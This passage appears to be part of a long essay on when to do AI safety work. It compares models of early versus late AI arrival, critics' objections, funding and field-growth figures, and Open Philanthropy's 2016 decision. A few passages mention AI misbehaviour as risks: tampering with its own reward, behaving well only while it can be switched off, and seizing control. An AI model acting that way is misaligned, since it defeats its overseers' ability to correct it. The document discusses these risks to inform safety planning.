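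Later modellers replaced the logarithm with a curve that allows for a slow start. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assumed that the chance of success rises in an S-shape, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, as people do more safety research and gain more influence over AI developers. They studied how fast a funder should spend, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's question because money saved now mostly helps if AI arrives later.

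Because the curve was S-shaped, the best plan depended on the funder's budget. A funder with ten times the assumed $4 billion did best by spending much faster, because it could reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while a funder with a tenth of that amount did best by saving to reach it later. If AI was expected soon, saving for a late arrival was only occasionally worthwhile. The chance of success in the near term had to be low, the gains had to be steep and within a funder's reach in a few decades, and the discount rate had to be low. Influence over AI developers also had to be unimportant or stay fairly cheap. In most of the cases modelled, the best plan was to spend at least 5 percent of capital a year, when the community was spending at most 3 percent. The modellers chose the inputs themselves and urged readers to try their own.

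### What Cotton-Barratt concluded

Of the four conclusions Cotton-Barratt drew from the models, he was most confident that work on the two scenarios was of similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one would therefore often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. For example, a mathematician with a promising idea for the early problem shouldn't drop it just because the late problem looks 50 percent better on average. The median estimates support the conclusion that the two are similar in value, though the highest set of estimates comes close to contradicting it.

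He also concluded that work on late arrival is valuable mainly because it attracts attention and more work, so people should choose and design it for that purpose. He was less sure how this growth value compares with the direct value of work on early arrival. Many people face that choice, but it can't be settled with his models, because each compares the two scenarios on the same kind of value. Settling it would require an estimate of how past work on the late problem compares with the total the early problem will receive, which he didn't ask his colleagues for.

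Cotton-Barratt's third conclusion was that his models weakly suggested more focus on early arrival, though he didn't treat their output as conclusive evidence. "Weakly" is about right, because one of his two models supported the opposite conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt's last point was that it might be worth spending effort on better estimates of these ratios, since few people had thought about them and colleagues could probably narrow their differences by sharing reasons. He then received $119,670 from the Future of Life Institute's grant programme to attempt this, in a project on "decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety" (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). He planned to measure nearsightedness by looking at how well people in the past had predicted what would help with future challenges, and to combine this with expert opinion and existing forecasts of when AI would arrive.

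By mid-2016 Cotton-Barratt had informal models of the main parameters, and thought the model also needed to separate scenarios in which one actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does. In his slides for a January 2017 talk on the project, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017), he said he would focus on framing and leave the answers aside. The slides reduce the earlier formulas to one line, in which the ratio of the value of two kinds of work equals the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. With the 2015 medians, the leverage ratio is 15 in the direct-value model and 3 in the growth model.

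### A portfolio of work for different dates

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt proposed that the community keep a portfolio, with separate efforts aimed at early and late arrival. He warned against neglecting either scenario and against looking for a single strategy to handle both. The direct-value model supports this because, as more people work on the early problem, its total *r*(*S*) rises and each extra unit of work is worth less. If the late problem will receive ten times as much work as the early one, early work is worth 3.3 times as much as late work. If the late problem will receive only about three times as much, an extra person's work is worth about the same on either.

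In a talk later made available on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt (2017) used four scenarios and suggested what to do in each.

| AI arrives in | What he suggested |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | People already in a position to act should do so, or help those who are. A degree followed by a doctorate would finish too late. |
| 10 to 25 years | People have time to build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields. |
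| 25 to 60 years | It matters more to build sound foundations in technical safety and governance than to build them quickly. |
| More than 60 years | Broad institutions can help later generations deal with problems that nobody can foresee now. |

Cotton-Barratt thought most reasonable people he knew gave each scenario at least some real probability. He argued that people who did only things that are useful whenever AI arrives would miss opportunities they could see only by thinking about a particular date. Planning for the most likely date would ignore leverage, which he defined roughly as how much a year of someone's best effort would change the outcome if a given scenario were real.

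Multiplying each scenario's likelihood by the leverage people had over it, then working on the scenario with the highest result, seemed closer to right to Cotton-Barratt. But he objected that leverage changes as people take the best opportunities, and that it differs between individuals, especially for the shortest timelines. A government adviser who already knows the people building AI may have a lot of leverage if it arrives in five years, while a first-year student may have almost none. (Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar distinction between researchers who can start at once and funders, whose money achieves more with more time.) Cotton-Barratt wanted the community to discuss how likely each scenario was, how much leverage it had over each, and how fast returns diminished. Individuals could then ask where the community's mix of work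 fell short and whether they were suited to fill the gap.

Cotton-Barratt said people should usually plan each project around one main scenario, because that forces them to check that their plan fits a world that might exist. He also applied the idea of comparative advantage to generations. For scenarios where AI arrives later, but not for the others, this led him to advice close to Ord's 2014 plan of building the field first and leaving most direct research to people who come later.

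### Work that will probably look wasted

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people without a model to guide them would do too little work aimed at early arrival. He thought their liking for close, concrete problems might draw them to it, but their fear of being wrong and looking silly could put them off. If the chance of early arrival is 1 percent, then in most of the other 99 cases it will seem afterwards that the true chance was close to zero. He wrote that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on something that will very likely look like a waste of time. He thought this fear was probably the stronger influence, which added to his case for more of this work.

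The same reasoning applies at higher probabilities, such as the 18 percent implied by his colleagues' median odds. At that probability, people who prepare for early arrival have a more than four in five chance of seeing AI come later than they planned for. Their work could still have been the best choice, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. But a funder who judges researchers by results, or a researcher who needs a reputation, has reason to avoid such work.

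Cotton-Barratt also saw a danger in work on early arrival. If it became too prominent and sounded too confident, people might stop listening when AI failed to appear on schedule, and preparation for late arrival, the more likely scenario, would suffer. In 2015 he thought the community could guard against this. In the 2017 talk he gave a starker example, in which people announce that AI will certainly come in five years, but it actually takes 25. By the fifteenth year, many people will have heard the warning before and won't want to pay attention. He thought such announcements would be a terrible idea even from someone who was certain about the five years.

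In 2020 someone asked Cotton-Barratt which of the scenarios he had in mind for the programme for young scholars that he directed at FHI. He said it was mostly the one about 40 years away, with the one about 15 years away a significant second (Cotton-Barratt 2020, *AMA*).

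## Objections to the early-arrival argument, and how the field grew

Cotton-Barratt's argument for preparing for early arrival assumes that research done now can help, and that the field will keep growing, so that people will have done much more work before AI arrives if it arrives late than if it arrives early. Most critics in this period doubted that research so far in advance could help, or that AI was close enough to need it. The assumption about growth drew less attention, but it is easier to check, because people have measured the field's size several times since.

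### Easy discoveries

The earliest objection appeared in the comments under Ord's 2014 essay, a year before Cotton-Barratt's report. A reader supposed that AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and that a lot of safety research would happen only after the first 20. An hour of research in 2014 would then be a larger share of the total if AI came in 10 years, which was a reason to do it soon. Someone replied that early researchers solve the easiest problems and make everyone else's work less effective, so the two effects should cancel out.

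The objector was right about when to work if the arrival date is known. Suppose researchers answer a list of AI safety questions in order, each harder than the last, and will have answered 60 by the time AI arrives in 2064. A volunteer in 2014 might answer the fifth question in a month, but someone else would have answered it a year or two later. Her answer frees that person to move on, so by 2064 researchers have also made a little progress on question 61. She would have added about as much by starting in 2060.

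But the reader was comparing two arrival dates. If AI arrives in 2024, researchers will have answered only 40 questions, and the volunteer's effort goes towards question 41. If question 61 takes ten times as much work as question 41, an hour of her time is worth ten times as much if AI comes early than if it comes later. This difference depends on how far down the list other people will get without her, regardless of how easy her own discoveries are.

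The objector nearly saw this, granting that there would be a reason to hurry if AI could arrive in 10 years and the safety work would take 20. But the objector doubted that the reader meant that, though the reader had written almost exactly that. The same reply contains the idea behind Cotton-Barratt's growth model, that early work can make the whole field grow. The objector thought this might be true of a technology like cultured meat but not of AI safety, and gave no reason.

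### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought most people should leave the problem alone for now. He had debated AI risk with Yudkowsky on a blog they once shared, and restated his side on that blog in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful, and in his view smarter, than most individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. Outsiders rarely need to worry about how a firm manages itself, because its owners have good reason to do it well. Hanson saw no reason the same arrangements shouldn't work for organisations that use AI. Since people understood so little about the design and motives of future systems, he asked why not mostly wait and deal with any problems later.

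Hanson made an exception for a sudden local takeoff, or "foom", in which one small team finds an improvement that lets its AI find further improvements, and within hours to months the system is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law and competition might not restrain such a system, so safety would depend more on its starting design. He thought foom unlikely, and concluded that anyone who agreed should see much less value in working on AI risk now.

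In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson made the general case for waiting, which is that people will know more later and will have more resources to work with if they save them now. He thought it was too early even for field-building, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to set up a field to study nuclear war. He argued that building a field makes sense only if the time it takes roughly matches the time left, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

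Hanson's confidence about the date came from his view that progress is not very "lumpy". If AI arrived in one unpredictable leap, and the average wait were 200 years, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it every year, starting with the next. Hanson granted that this would be reason enough to act now. But if progress comes in many small steps, AI will arrive close to the average date and is very unlikely to come much earlier. He expected small steps because most innovation has worked that way. The best locomotives since about 1800, for example, improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain.

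If an unpredictable leap to AI has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, that adds up to about 10 percent over the first 20 years and another 20 percent over the next 50. The odds of early against late arrival are then about 0.5. That is higher than the 0.22 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave, and high enough for both of his models to favour early work. So someone could think that AI is probably centuries away and still prefer safety work aimed at the next 20 years to safety work aimed at the following 50. Hanson rejected the idea of such a leap, and without it his dates imply almost no chance of early arrival.

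*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, lists reasons to hurry that don't depend on one AI taking over the world in a few months. Human property rights might not last once AI systems are far more capable than people. Giving an AI human values probably makes it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up. And a change that is slow for machines could still be too fast for people to respond to.

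In the discussion under the reply, Hanson wrote that "Solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." He saw a strong case for saving today's resources if clear signs of danger would later bring in far more. Others doubted that extra people could speed up progress so late. One guessed that a software team's output is proportional to the time it spends multiplied by the logarithm of its size. By that rule, 10 programmers working for 20 years produce five times as much as 100 programmers working for two, though both groups put in 200 years of labour. The same person added that small teams working separately on one breakthrough would do better, because each has its own chance of finding it. Ord had raised the same issue, which he called serial depth. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which pattern AI safety would follow.

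The reply's author also questioned whether waiting would produce more resources. A researcher who stops working on the problem today doesn't add researchers later. A funder can save, but once the signs are clear, there will be plenty of other money and skilled people will still be scarce. Hanson's advice works best if the field will be short of money when the danger is close, but the author thought it would be short of talent.

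Another participant supposed a 50 percent chance of foom, and assumed that if foom didn't happen, clear evidence of danger would raise funding tenfold. On those assumptions, the participant argued, people should prepare for foom today and leave the other case to more reluctant funders. This is Cotton-Barratt's argument, but based on how much warning there is instead of when AI arrives. It also points to a weakness in his use of dates, since early arrival is a sign of neglect only to the extent that it also means little warning. An AI that arrives in 2030 after several years of obvious trouble could get more safety work than one that arrives by surprise in 2045.

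Much of the disagreement was about how likely AI was to arrive soon. When Hanson asked for a good argument that it would, one respondent admitted not knowing of a really good one, and quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35 percent chance within 20, but said he was very uncertain about both. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. With the other median estimates unchanged, both of Cotton-Barratt's models favour early work at Christiano's odds and late work at anything like Hanson's. The respondent's own case for early work depended less on the date, because the hardest problems seemed to be philosophical and might take a century, in which case starting ten years before AI arrived would be hopeless.

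Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, had made a similar case on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015. Some of his readers accepted that AI would one day be dangerous but saw no point in working on it yet. They discussed an analogy in which Alan Turing tries to solve computer hacking in 1945 and suggests locking the punch cards in a box. Alexander himself was only about 50 percent confident that useful research was possible in 2015, and equally confident that people should start then.

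He answered that some problems affect broad classes of minds, so people can study them before they know what the dangerous systems will look like. For example, a system that learns from rewards may find a way to set its own reward to the maximum and stop doing its task. A system that multiplies probabilities by payoffs may obey anyone who threatens it with a large enough punishment, however unlikely that punishment is. A system that follows orders literally may, when told to cure cancer, kill everyone who could get it. He proposed studying such problems early, so that nobody would waste the last years before AI on the basics.

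Alexander also gave reasons not to leave this to later researchers, who would have real systems to test. An AI that behaves well while people can switch it off may behave differently once they can't, so tests on weak systems could mislead. Even 25 years, the median wait for AI in the FHI survey, might be too short, since philosophers had discussed Pascal's wager, an old version of the problem with threats, for 345 years without finding a general solution.

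Some of his examples have held up better than others. AI companies still train their models with rewards, so reward tampering remains a practical concern. The problem of literal orders looks less serious than it did, because developers no longer have to write human values down as rules. In 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote that current systems may have an advantage because they learn a lot about human values from the text they train on. Some early work addressed a version of the problem that later technology changed, which is the loss Ord called nearsightedness. Nobody in 2015 could have been sure which work that would be.

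Hanson returned to the question in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), writing that the conversation had grown much larger and that no one in it seemed to have engaged with him for years. He had warned in the 2019 interview that loud public worry long before the danger was acute would lead people to dismiss it later. Cotton-Barratt shared this fear but still wanted people to prepare for early arrival.

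### Whether anyone can steer AI this early

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, raised a different doubt in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He accepted that AI would probably change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but argued that people who foresee such a change might still have little power to shape it. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today, he suggested, could probably have done little about it. It is also hard to imagine what someone working on early electricity or the steam engine could have done to produce a good effect that was both lasting and foreseeable.

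Garfinkel then examined three ways in which work on AI might have lasting effects. AI could make war between great powers more likely, but researchers had barely studied whether it would, and even a fairly large war might not change the distant future. Decisions about AI could lock in a good or bad outcome, but apart from the major religions, he found few human choices that had lasted for more than centuries. The third way was through accidents, the case that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued in most detail. He thought their scenarios relied on a single system making a huge jump in ability and only then receiving a goal. In most machine learning, researchers instead give feedback on a system's behaviour while it becomes more capable.

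If this objection is right, it weakens the case for both early and late work. Early work could be worth three times as much as late work and still not be worth doing if neither makes a foreseeable difference. But Garfinkel's doubts about sudden jumps apply more to early work, because without a jump, even an early arrival would probably come with visible accidents in weaker systems, and more people would respond to them.

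Despite his objections, Garfinkel called himself fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance, because no other cause offered strong assurance of improving the distant future and this one had at least plausible ways to do so. He also considered it extraordinarily neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people in the world working on it with the very long term in mind. In effect, he accepted the part of Cotton-Barratt's reasoning that gives more value to work in a small field. But he wanted a much stronger written case before the community committed more to it. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response on LessWrong, agrees that the case needed strengthening and that it had no good critics, since sceptical machine-learning researchers thought it too obviously wrong to be worth their time. When Garfinkel appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in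 July 2020, he still supported the continued expansion of AI safety.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill objected that many of his colleagues were far too confident that the present century was the most influential of all. They seemed to give this at least a 10 percent chance, and often more than 30 percent. He called one time more influential than another if people who care about the very long run would rather have an extra unit of resources for direct work at that time than at the other.

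MacAskill calculated that a 0.01 percent chance of civilisation lasting a trillion years gives an expected million centuries. Even if the most influential century must fall in the first tenth, the starting probability that it is this one is 1 in 100,000. Strong-looking evidence should raise that figure, but people who lived through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars could also have believed they were living at the turning point of history. MacAskill supposed that a century that isn't the turning point has about a 1 percent chance of looking like one. The evidence can then multiply the probability by at most 100, to 1 in 1,000. His own estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called that range made-up and unstable.

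He also argued from the growth of knowledge. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done best to pass resources on, because nobody then knew about AI or how to reason about long-run effects. Even someone in 1990 would have missed the risks that people worried about in 2019. If later generations will know much more than people today, people today should perhaps save money and build a movement for them to use. This is close to Ord's 2014 advice, but the wait could be far longer.

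MacAskill made no firm claim about what people should do, and said that even a 0.1 percent chance that this is the crucial century might justify investing significant resources in the work that would be best if it were. His argument is also of limited use for choosing between AI dates. Early and late arrival as Cotton-Barratt defined them both fall before 2085, so most of the choice lies within one century. People also cannot pass on savings or recruits if AI arrives in 2030 and causes a catastrophe that leaves nobody to receive them.

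MacAskill questioned the belief behind the debate, that control over the future may be decided once and for all when AI arrives. Anyone who holds that belief has to think that the arguments for it are much stronger evidence than earlier generations had for their own turning points. He thought they weren't, because they were informal and few outsiders had examined them closely. He developed the argument in a later paper. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Are we living at the hinge of history?*, he still thought that ours was probably not the crucial time and that the case for investing was strong.

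### What else affects leverage

Neglectedness was the main source of leverage in the 2015 models, and later discussions added others. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI, noticed that he had come to expect AI sooner and asked what should make someone favour plans for short or long timelines. He and others listed reasons on both sides. If AI came soon, people worried about safety already worked at the companies likely to build it, while later a government or a less sympathetic company might be in charge. A war or another disaster before AI arrived could also remove any chance to influence it, which was another reason to favour plans for short timelines. In favour of plans for long timelines, money and knowledge would accumulate, although the field did not seem to lack money.

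Kokotajlo's list also includes the possibility, which the 2015 median guess does not show, that safety would be neglected if AI came very late as well as very soon. If progress stalled for decades, people might stop thinking about AI, and the public might remember those who had warned about it as doomsayers. The field could then be smaller when AI arrived than it was in 2020. Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a lot of weight to futures like this, in which few others work on safety.

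In its January 2026 note, Forethought questioned whether saving the world is worth the same at every date. It compared scenarios in which AI systems are doing all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of reducing the risk that AI seizes control is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be if it didn't. People can also improve that future, which is worth more when a takeover is less likely.

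Two people at Forethought, whom the note calls Mia and Will, each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. For each date, they each multiplied the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Value of the future without a takeover, Mia | Value of the future without a takeover, Will |
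|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower than the 2035 figures mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a small group to take control. The 2045 figures are lower because China is more likely to lead by then, and Mia and Will both thought that concentration of power was a greater risk in that case. By Mia's figures, someone should prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29 percent more in the 2027 scenario. By Will's figures, the threshold is 54 percent.

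These numbers are fragile. The four probabilities behind Mia's 2045 figure actually multiply to 0.16, and Mia and Will said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Including a difference of 29 to 54 percent as an extra ratio in Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model would lower the median result from 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6. This is only a rough guide because the two analyses use different dates, but an effect of that size wouldn't reverse the result.

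Forethought's conclusions depended more on the kind of work. It concluded that researchers who can start at once should plan for early dates, while funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully at short notice. It thought people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, should tentatively plan for about 2045, because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare and so makes it more likely that there will be a future to improve.

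The commenter who told Ord in 2026 that most people should still focus on early arrival gave two further reasons. Early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove, and people probably think more clearly about plans for the near future than about distant ones. The commenter was most sympathetic to a counterargument like Forethought's, that much of the work should go into improving the future and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. The commenter accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. Both sides therefore agree on a good deal about people who can start safety research today, and differ more about how much effort should go to other kinds of work.

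### How the field grew

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed in 2015 that people would have done ten times as much safety work before AI arrived if it arrived late as if it arrived early. Readers can use later counts to judge whether the field has grown enough to make that guess plausible.

| Year | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Yearly spending on AI safety | about $3 million | 80,000 Hours |
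| 2017 | Yearly spending on AI safety | about $9 million | 80,000 Hours |
| 2017 | People working on it | under 100 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | Full-time equivalents | about 400 (300 technical, 100 other) | Effective Altruism Forum count |
| 2025 | Full-time equivalents | about 1,100 (600 technical, 500 other) | Effective Altruism Forum count |

The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the staff at known organisations. The count is probably too low, because it missed some organisations that readers named and leaves out people at AI companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

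Spending tripled in the two years to 2017, growing about 73 percent a year. Headcount rose at least elevenfold between 2017 and 2025, or about 35 percent a year. That is faster than the effective altruism community as a whole, which Forethought estimates has grown 10 to 25 percent a year. Most of the recent increase in headcount came from governance and other non-technical roles, which grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical staff doubled.

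The formula uses all the work done by the time AI arrives, so the yearly headcounts have to be added up. If the field grew steadily between counts, people did about 1,100 person-years of work from 2017 to 2022 and about 2,100 from 2022 to 2025. The total is about 3,200 person-years, two thirds of it from the last three years. The midpoints of Cotton-Barratt's early and late periods are 2025 and 2060. If the field had stopped growing in 2025 and stayed at 1,100 people until 2060, the total by then would be about 42,000 person-years, or 13 times the 2025 total. If it grew 10 percent a year instead, the total would be about a hundred times the 2025 total.

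So the guess of tenfold was reasonable and may have been too low. The direct-value model favours late work only if the gap is smaller than about threefold, which would have required the field to shrink to fewer than 200 people after 2025 and stay there for 35 years. A long stall like the one on Kokotajlo's list could cause that, but ordinary slow growth couldn't.

The field's growth supports the assumption that later work is less neglected, but it also means that preparing for early arrival is less neglected than it was. If the field had done 300 person-years of work by 2017, one more would have raised the total by a third of a percent. By 2025, one more would have raised it by about a thirtieth of a percent. On these figures, the argument for taking up safety research because almost nobody was doing it was about ten times stronger in 2017 than in 2025.

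The counts can't show which of Cotton-Barratt's two models is closer to the truth, because that depends on why the field grew. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists some of the steps. In 2015 there was a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, an open letter and the founding of OpenAI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area, a research centre for human-compatible AI opened, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper Amodei co-wrote, described safety problems in terms that machine-learning researchers recognised. People already in the field brought about several of these, as the growth model assumes. But much of the growth after 2022 probably came from the public success of AI products, which fits the direct-value model because that success would have drawn people in without any earlier safety work.

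Hanson's test for field-building is that the time it takes should roughly match the time left. The field took about eight years to grow from under 100 people to more than 1,000. By that test, starting in 2015 would have been early if AI were a century away, but about right if it were 20 years away.

Work on making AI more capable also grew, from a much larger base. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million US job postings for AI developers between January 2010 and February 2026, or close to 100,000 a year. Postings aren't the same as people in jobs, so this figure can't be compared directly with the safety headcount, but the difference in scale is clear. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that company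 spending on safety staff looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems.

Faster progress on capabilities makes failure more likely but leaves the value of an extra researcher about the same, as long as it doesn't also change the date AI arrives. Suppose that larger and stranger systems make the safety problem ten times harder, so that solving it takes between 100 and 10 million years of work instead of between 10 and 1 million, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If people have done 1,000 years of work, the chance that they have solved it falls from 40 to 20 percent. The chance that one more year solves it is still about 1 in 11,500, because the range still spans five orders of magnitude.

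Forecasts made in 2026 still differed widely on when AI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reported that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it came before 2100. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2032.

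## Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritise AI risk

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then still part of GiveWell.) In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), he estimated when transformative AI might arrive. In a second post that month he explained why the estimate justified a large commitment and what he planned to do.

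Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He described three ways AI could qualify as transformative. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then changes the world. It could do the work behind most of the world's jobs, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive a change as large as the industrial revolution. AI could do any of these without matching people at everything, so a 10 percent chance of transformative AI is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance of human-level AI.

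### What the two grades of robustness meant

Karnofsky held the 10 percent figure with "moderate robustness" and a 1 percent figure with "high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would produce a probability of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1 percent.

For comparison, someone who has just picked up a coin and someone who has tossed it 10,000 times may both give a 50 percent chance of heads. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, the first person has good reason to suspect the coin is biased, while the second hardly needs to change their estimate.

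The distinction mattered to Karnofsky because he had previously argued against giving money based on probabilities that nobody had a real basis for. He wrote that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" was not a good enough reason to call it reasonably high. He thought this case was different because he and his advisers had spent a year looking for reasons to put the probability below 10 percent and had not found them. He expected that changing his mind would take at least another 6 to 12 months of work.

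### The evidence for 10 percent

Karnofsky gave little weight to expert surveys. He thought the most useful one was FHI's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, whose median and mean dates for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI both fell within his 20-year window. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. They might have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early, or they might have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the new money and researchers, which would make them too late. He also looked at trends in computing power. Affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, or might do so within 20 years, but he thought this was weak evidence about what AI would be able to do.

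He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, who were all early in their careers and close friends of his. With three other young researchers, they drafted a list of "core open problems", important kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. They wanted to know whether AI would need very many specialised insights or only a few general ones.

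Recent results suggested that a few more breakthroughs might be enough to produce transformative AI. Deep learning, in which layered networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, had cut the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. Similar methods had improved speech recognition, and in March 2016 a system that used them beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more equally broad breakthroughs, would lead to transformative AI. The list of open problems didn't look especially long, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the six researchers' views pointed to a chance of 10 percent or more.

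He also said his estimate would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, if the advisers had given lower figures, or, to a lesser extent, if surveys or hardware trends had pointed to later dates. He gave a chance of 5 percent or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he did not assign 10 percent to every dramatic technology.

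Some people pointed out that AI researchers had made overconfident forecasts before. He replied that this had happened in at least one period, but that researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s.

The estimate still depended mostly on six people, and Karnofsky admitted that they were not a representative sample. Researchers who think transformative AI is far-fetched are unlikely to spend months listing the obstacles to it, so his group may have had the same bias as the surveys. Outsiders couldn't check the reasoning because the list was private when he wrote. Karnofsky also put the burden of proof on the sceptics by saying he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10 percent. With so little evidence in either direction, someone who started from 3 percent could have said the same about a higher figure.

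### Ten percent in 20 years as a yearly chance

If the chance of transformative AI is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over 20 years is about 0.53 percent a year, or 1 in 190 (1 − 0.9^(1/20) = 0.0053). Karnofsky's more robust figure of 1 percent over the same period is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

AI researchers probably need several advances before transformative AI is possible, so the chance should be lower in the next year than in the twentieth. The table compares a constant yearly chance with one that starts near zero and rises steadily, passing 1 percent in the twentieth year. Both add up to a 10 percent chance over 20 years.

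| | Constant yearly chance | Rising yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Within 10 years | 5% | 3% |
| Within 20 years | 10% | 10% |
| Within 50 years | 23% | 48% |
| Within 100 years | 41% | 93% |
| Share of the first 70 years' chance that falls in the first 20 | 32% | 14% |

Karnofsky's other statements fit between the two columns. He thought the surveys implied a chance of at least 90 percent well within 200 years, but a constant yearly chance gives only 65 percent after 200 years. He also wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", but a rising yearly chance leaves only a 7 percent chance of it taking that long.

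Cotton-Barratt's two models, with their median inputs, both favour early work over late work only if the share in the last row is above 25 percent. His models were about human-level AI, so the comparison is rough. But with the same 10 percent forecast, both models favour early work if the yearly chance is constant, and they disagree if it rises. A forecast for a single date therefore isn't enough to decide how much to prepare for early arrival.

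### What the date changed

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much useful work people could do on them). Karnofsky's beliefs about when AI would arrive affected his view of two of these.

He saw AI as unusually important because transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. He thought an accident of that size was not very likely, since people would take measures to prevent it, but the stakes were high enough for it to count heavily. The chance that any of this would matter within 20 years might be only 10 percent, but he thought the stakes were more than ten times those of a cause certain to matter in that period, which was enough to make up for the low odds.

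Holden Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should treat a 20-year timeline as "urgent", because much of the best past philanthropy had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it helped organisations and fields to grow. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority than he planned for 2016.

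Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been about tractability. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became transformative that safety research done at the time would probably be irrelevant, an extreme version of what Ord called nearsightedness. He now thought this objection carried much less weight if AI arrived within 20 years, because it would be more likely to resemble the systems researchers already had. After more conversations about technical problems, he had also come to believe that a substantial amount of work was worth doing whenever AI came, so he would still have had a case for technical research if he had expected AI later.

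### Why an urgent date led to slow work

Cotton-Barratt had argued that direct research suited an early arrival of AI and field-building a late one. Karnofsky argued that the work was urgent because AI might arrive early, but he chose mostly field-building. He wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, and he thought giving "steady, long-term support as fields and institutions grow" was one of the things philanthropists do best.

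His position as a funder explains part of the difference. A mathematician can start direct research immediately, but a foundation has to find people to fund, and in 2016 there were few. He also saw little conflict between the two kinds of work, because he thought it would be difficult to build a community of safety researchers without concrete problems for them to work on. A grant for good technical research could pay for results and also attract new researchers.

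Field-building can be worthwhile even if AI arrives within 20 years. The mathematics graduate from the earlier example could do two years of research or find a recruit who starts work nine years from now. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, the recruit would do no work if it came in the first nine years and up to 11 years of work if it came later. The average across all arrival dates is three years, compared with 1.9 years for the graduate's own research. Recruiting therefore produces more work on average, although research would produce more if AI came in the first 11 years.

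But the recruit works when the field is larger, so each of those years adds less. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the two choices are about equal if the field starts with five years' worth of its current output and doesn't grow. If it grows, her own research is better. So Cotton-Barratt's advice holds for early arrival, but not by a wide margin.

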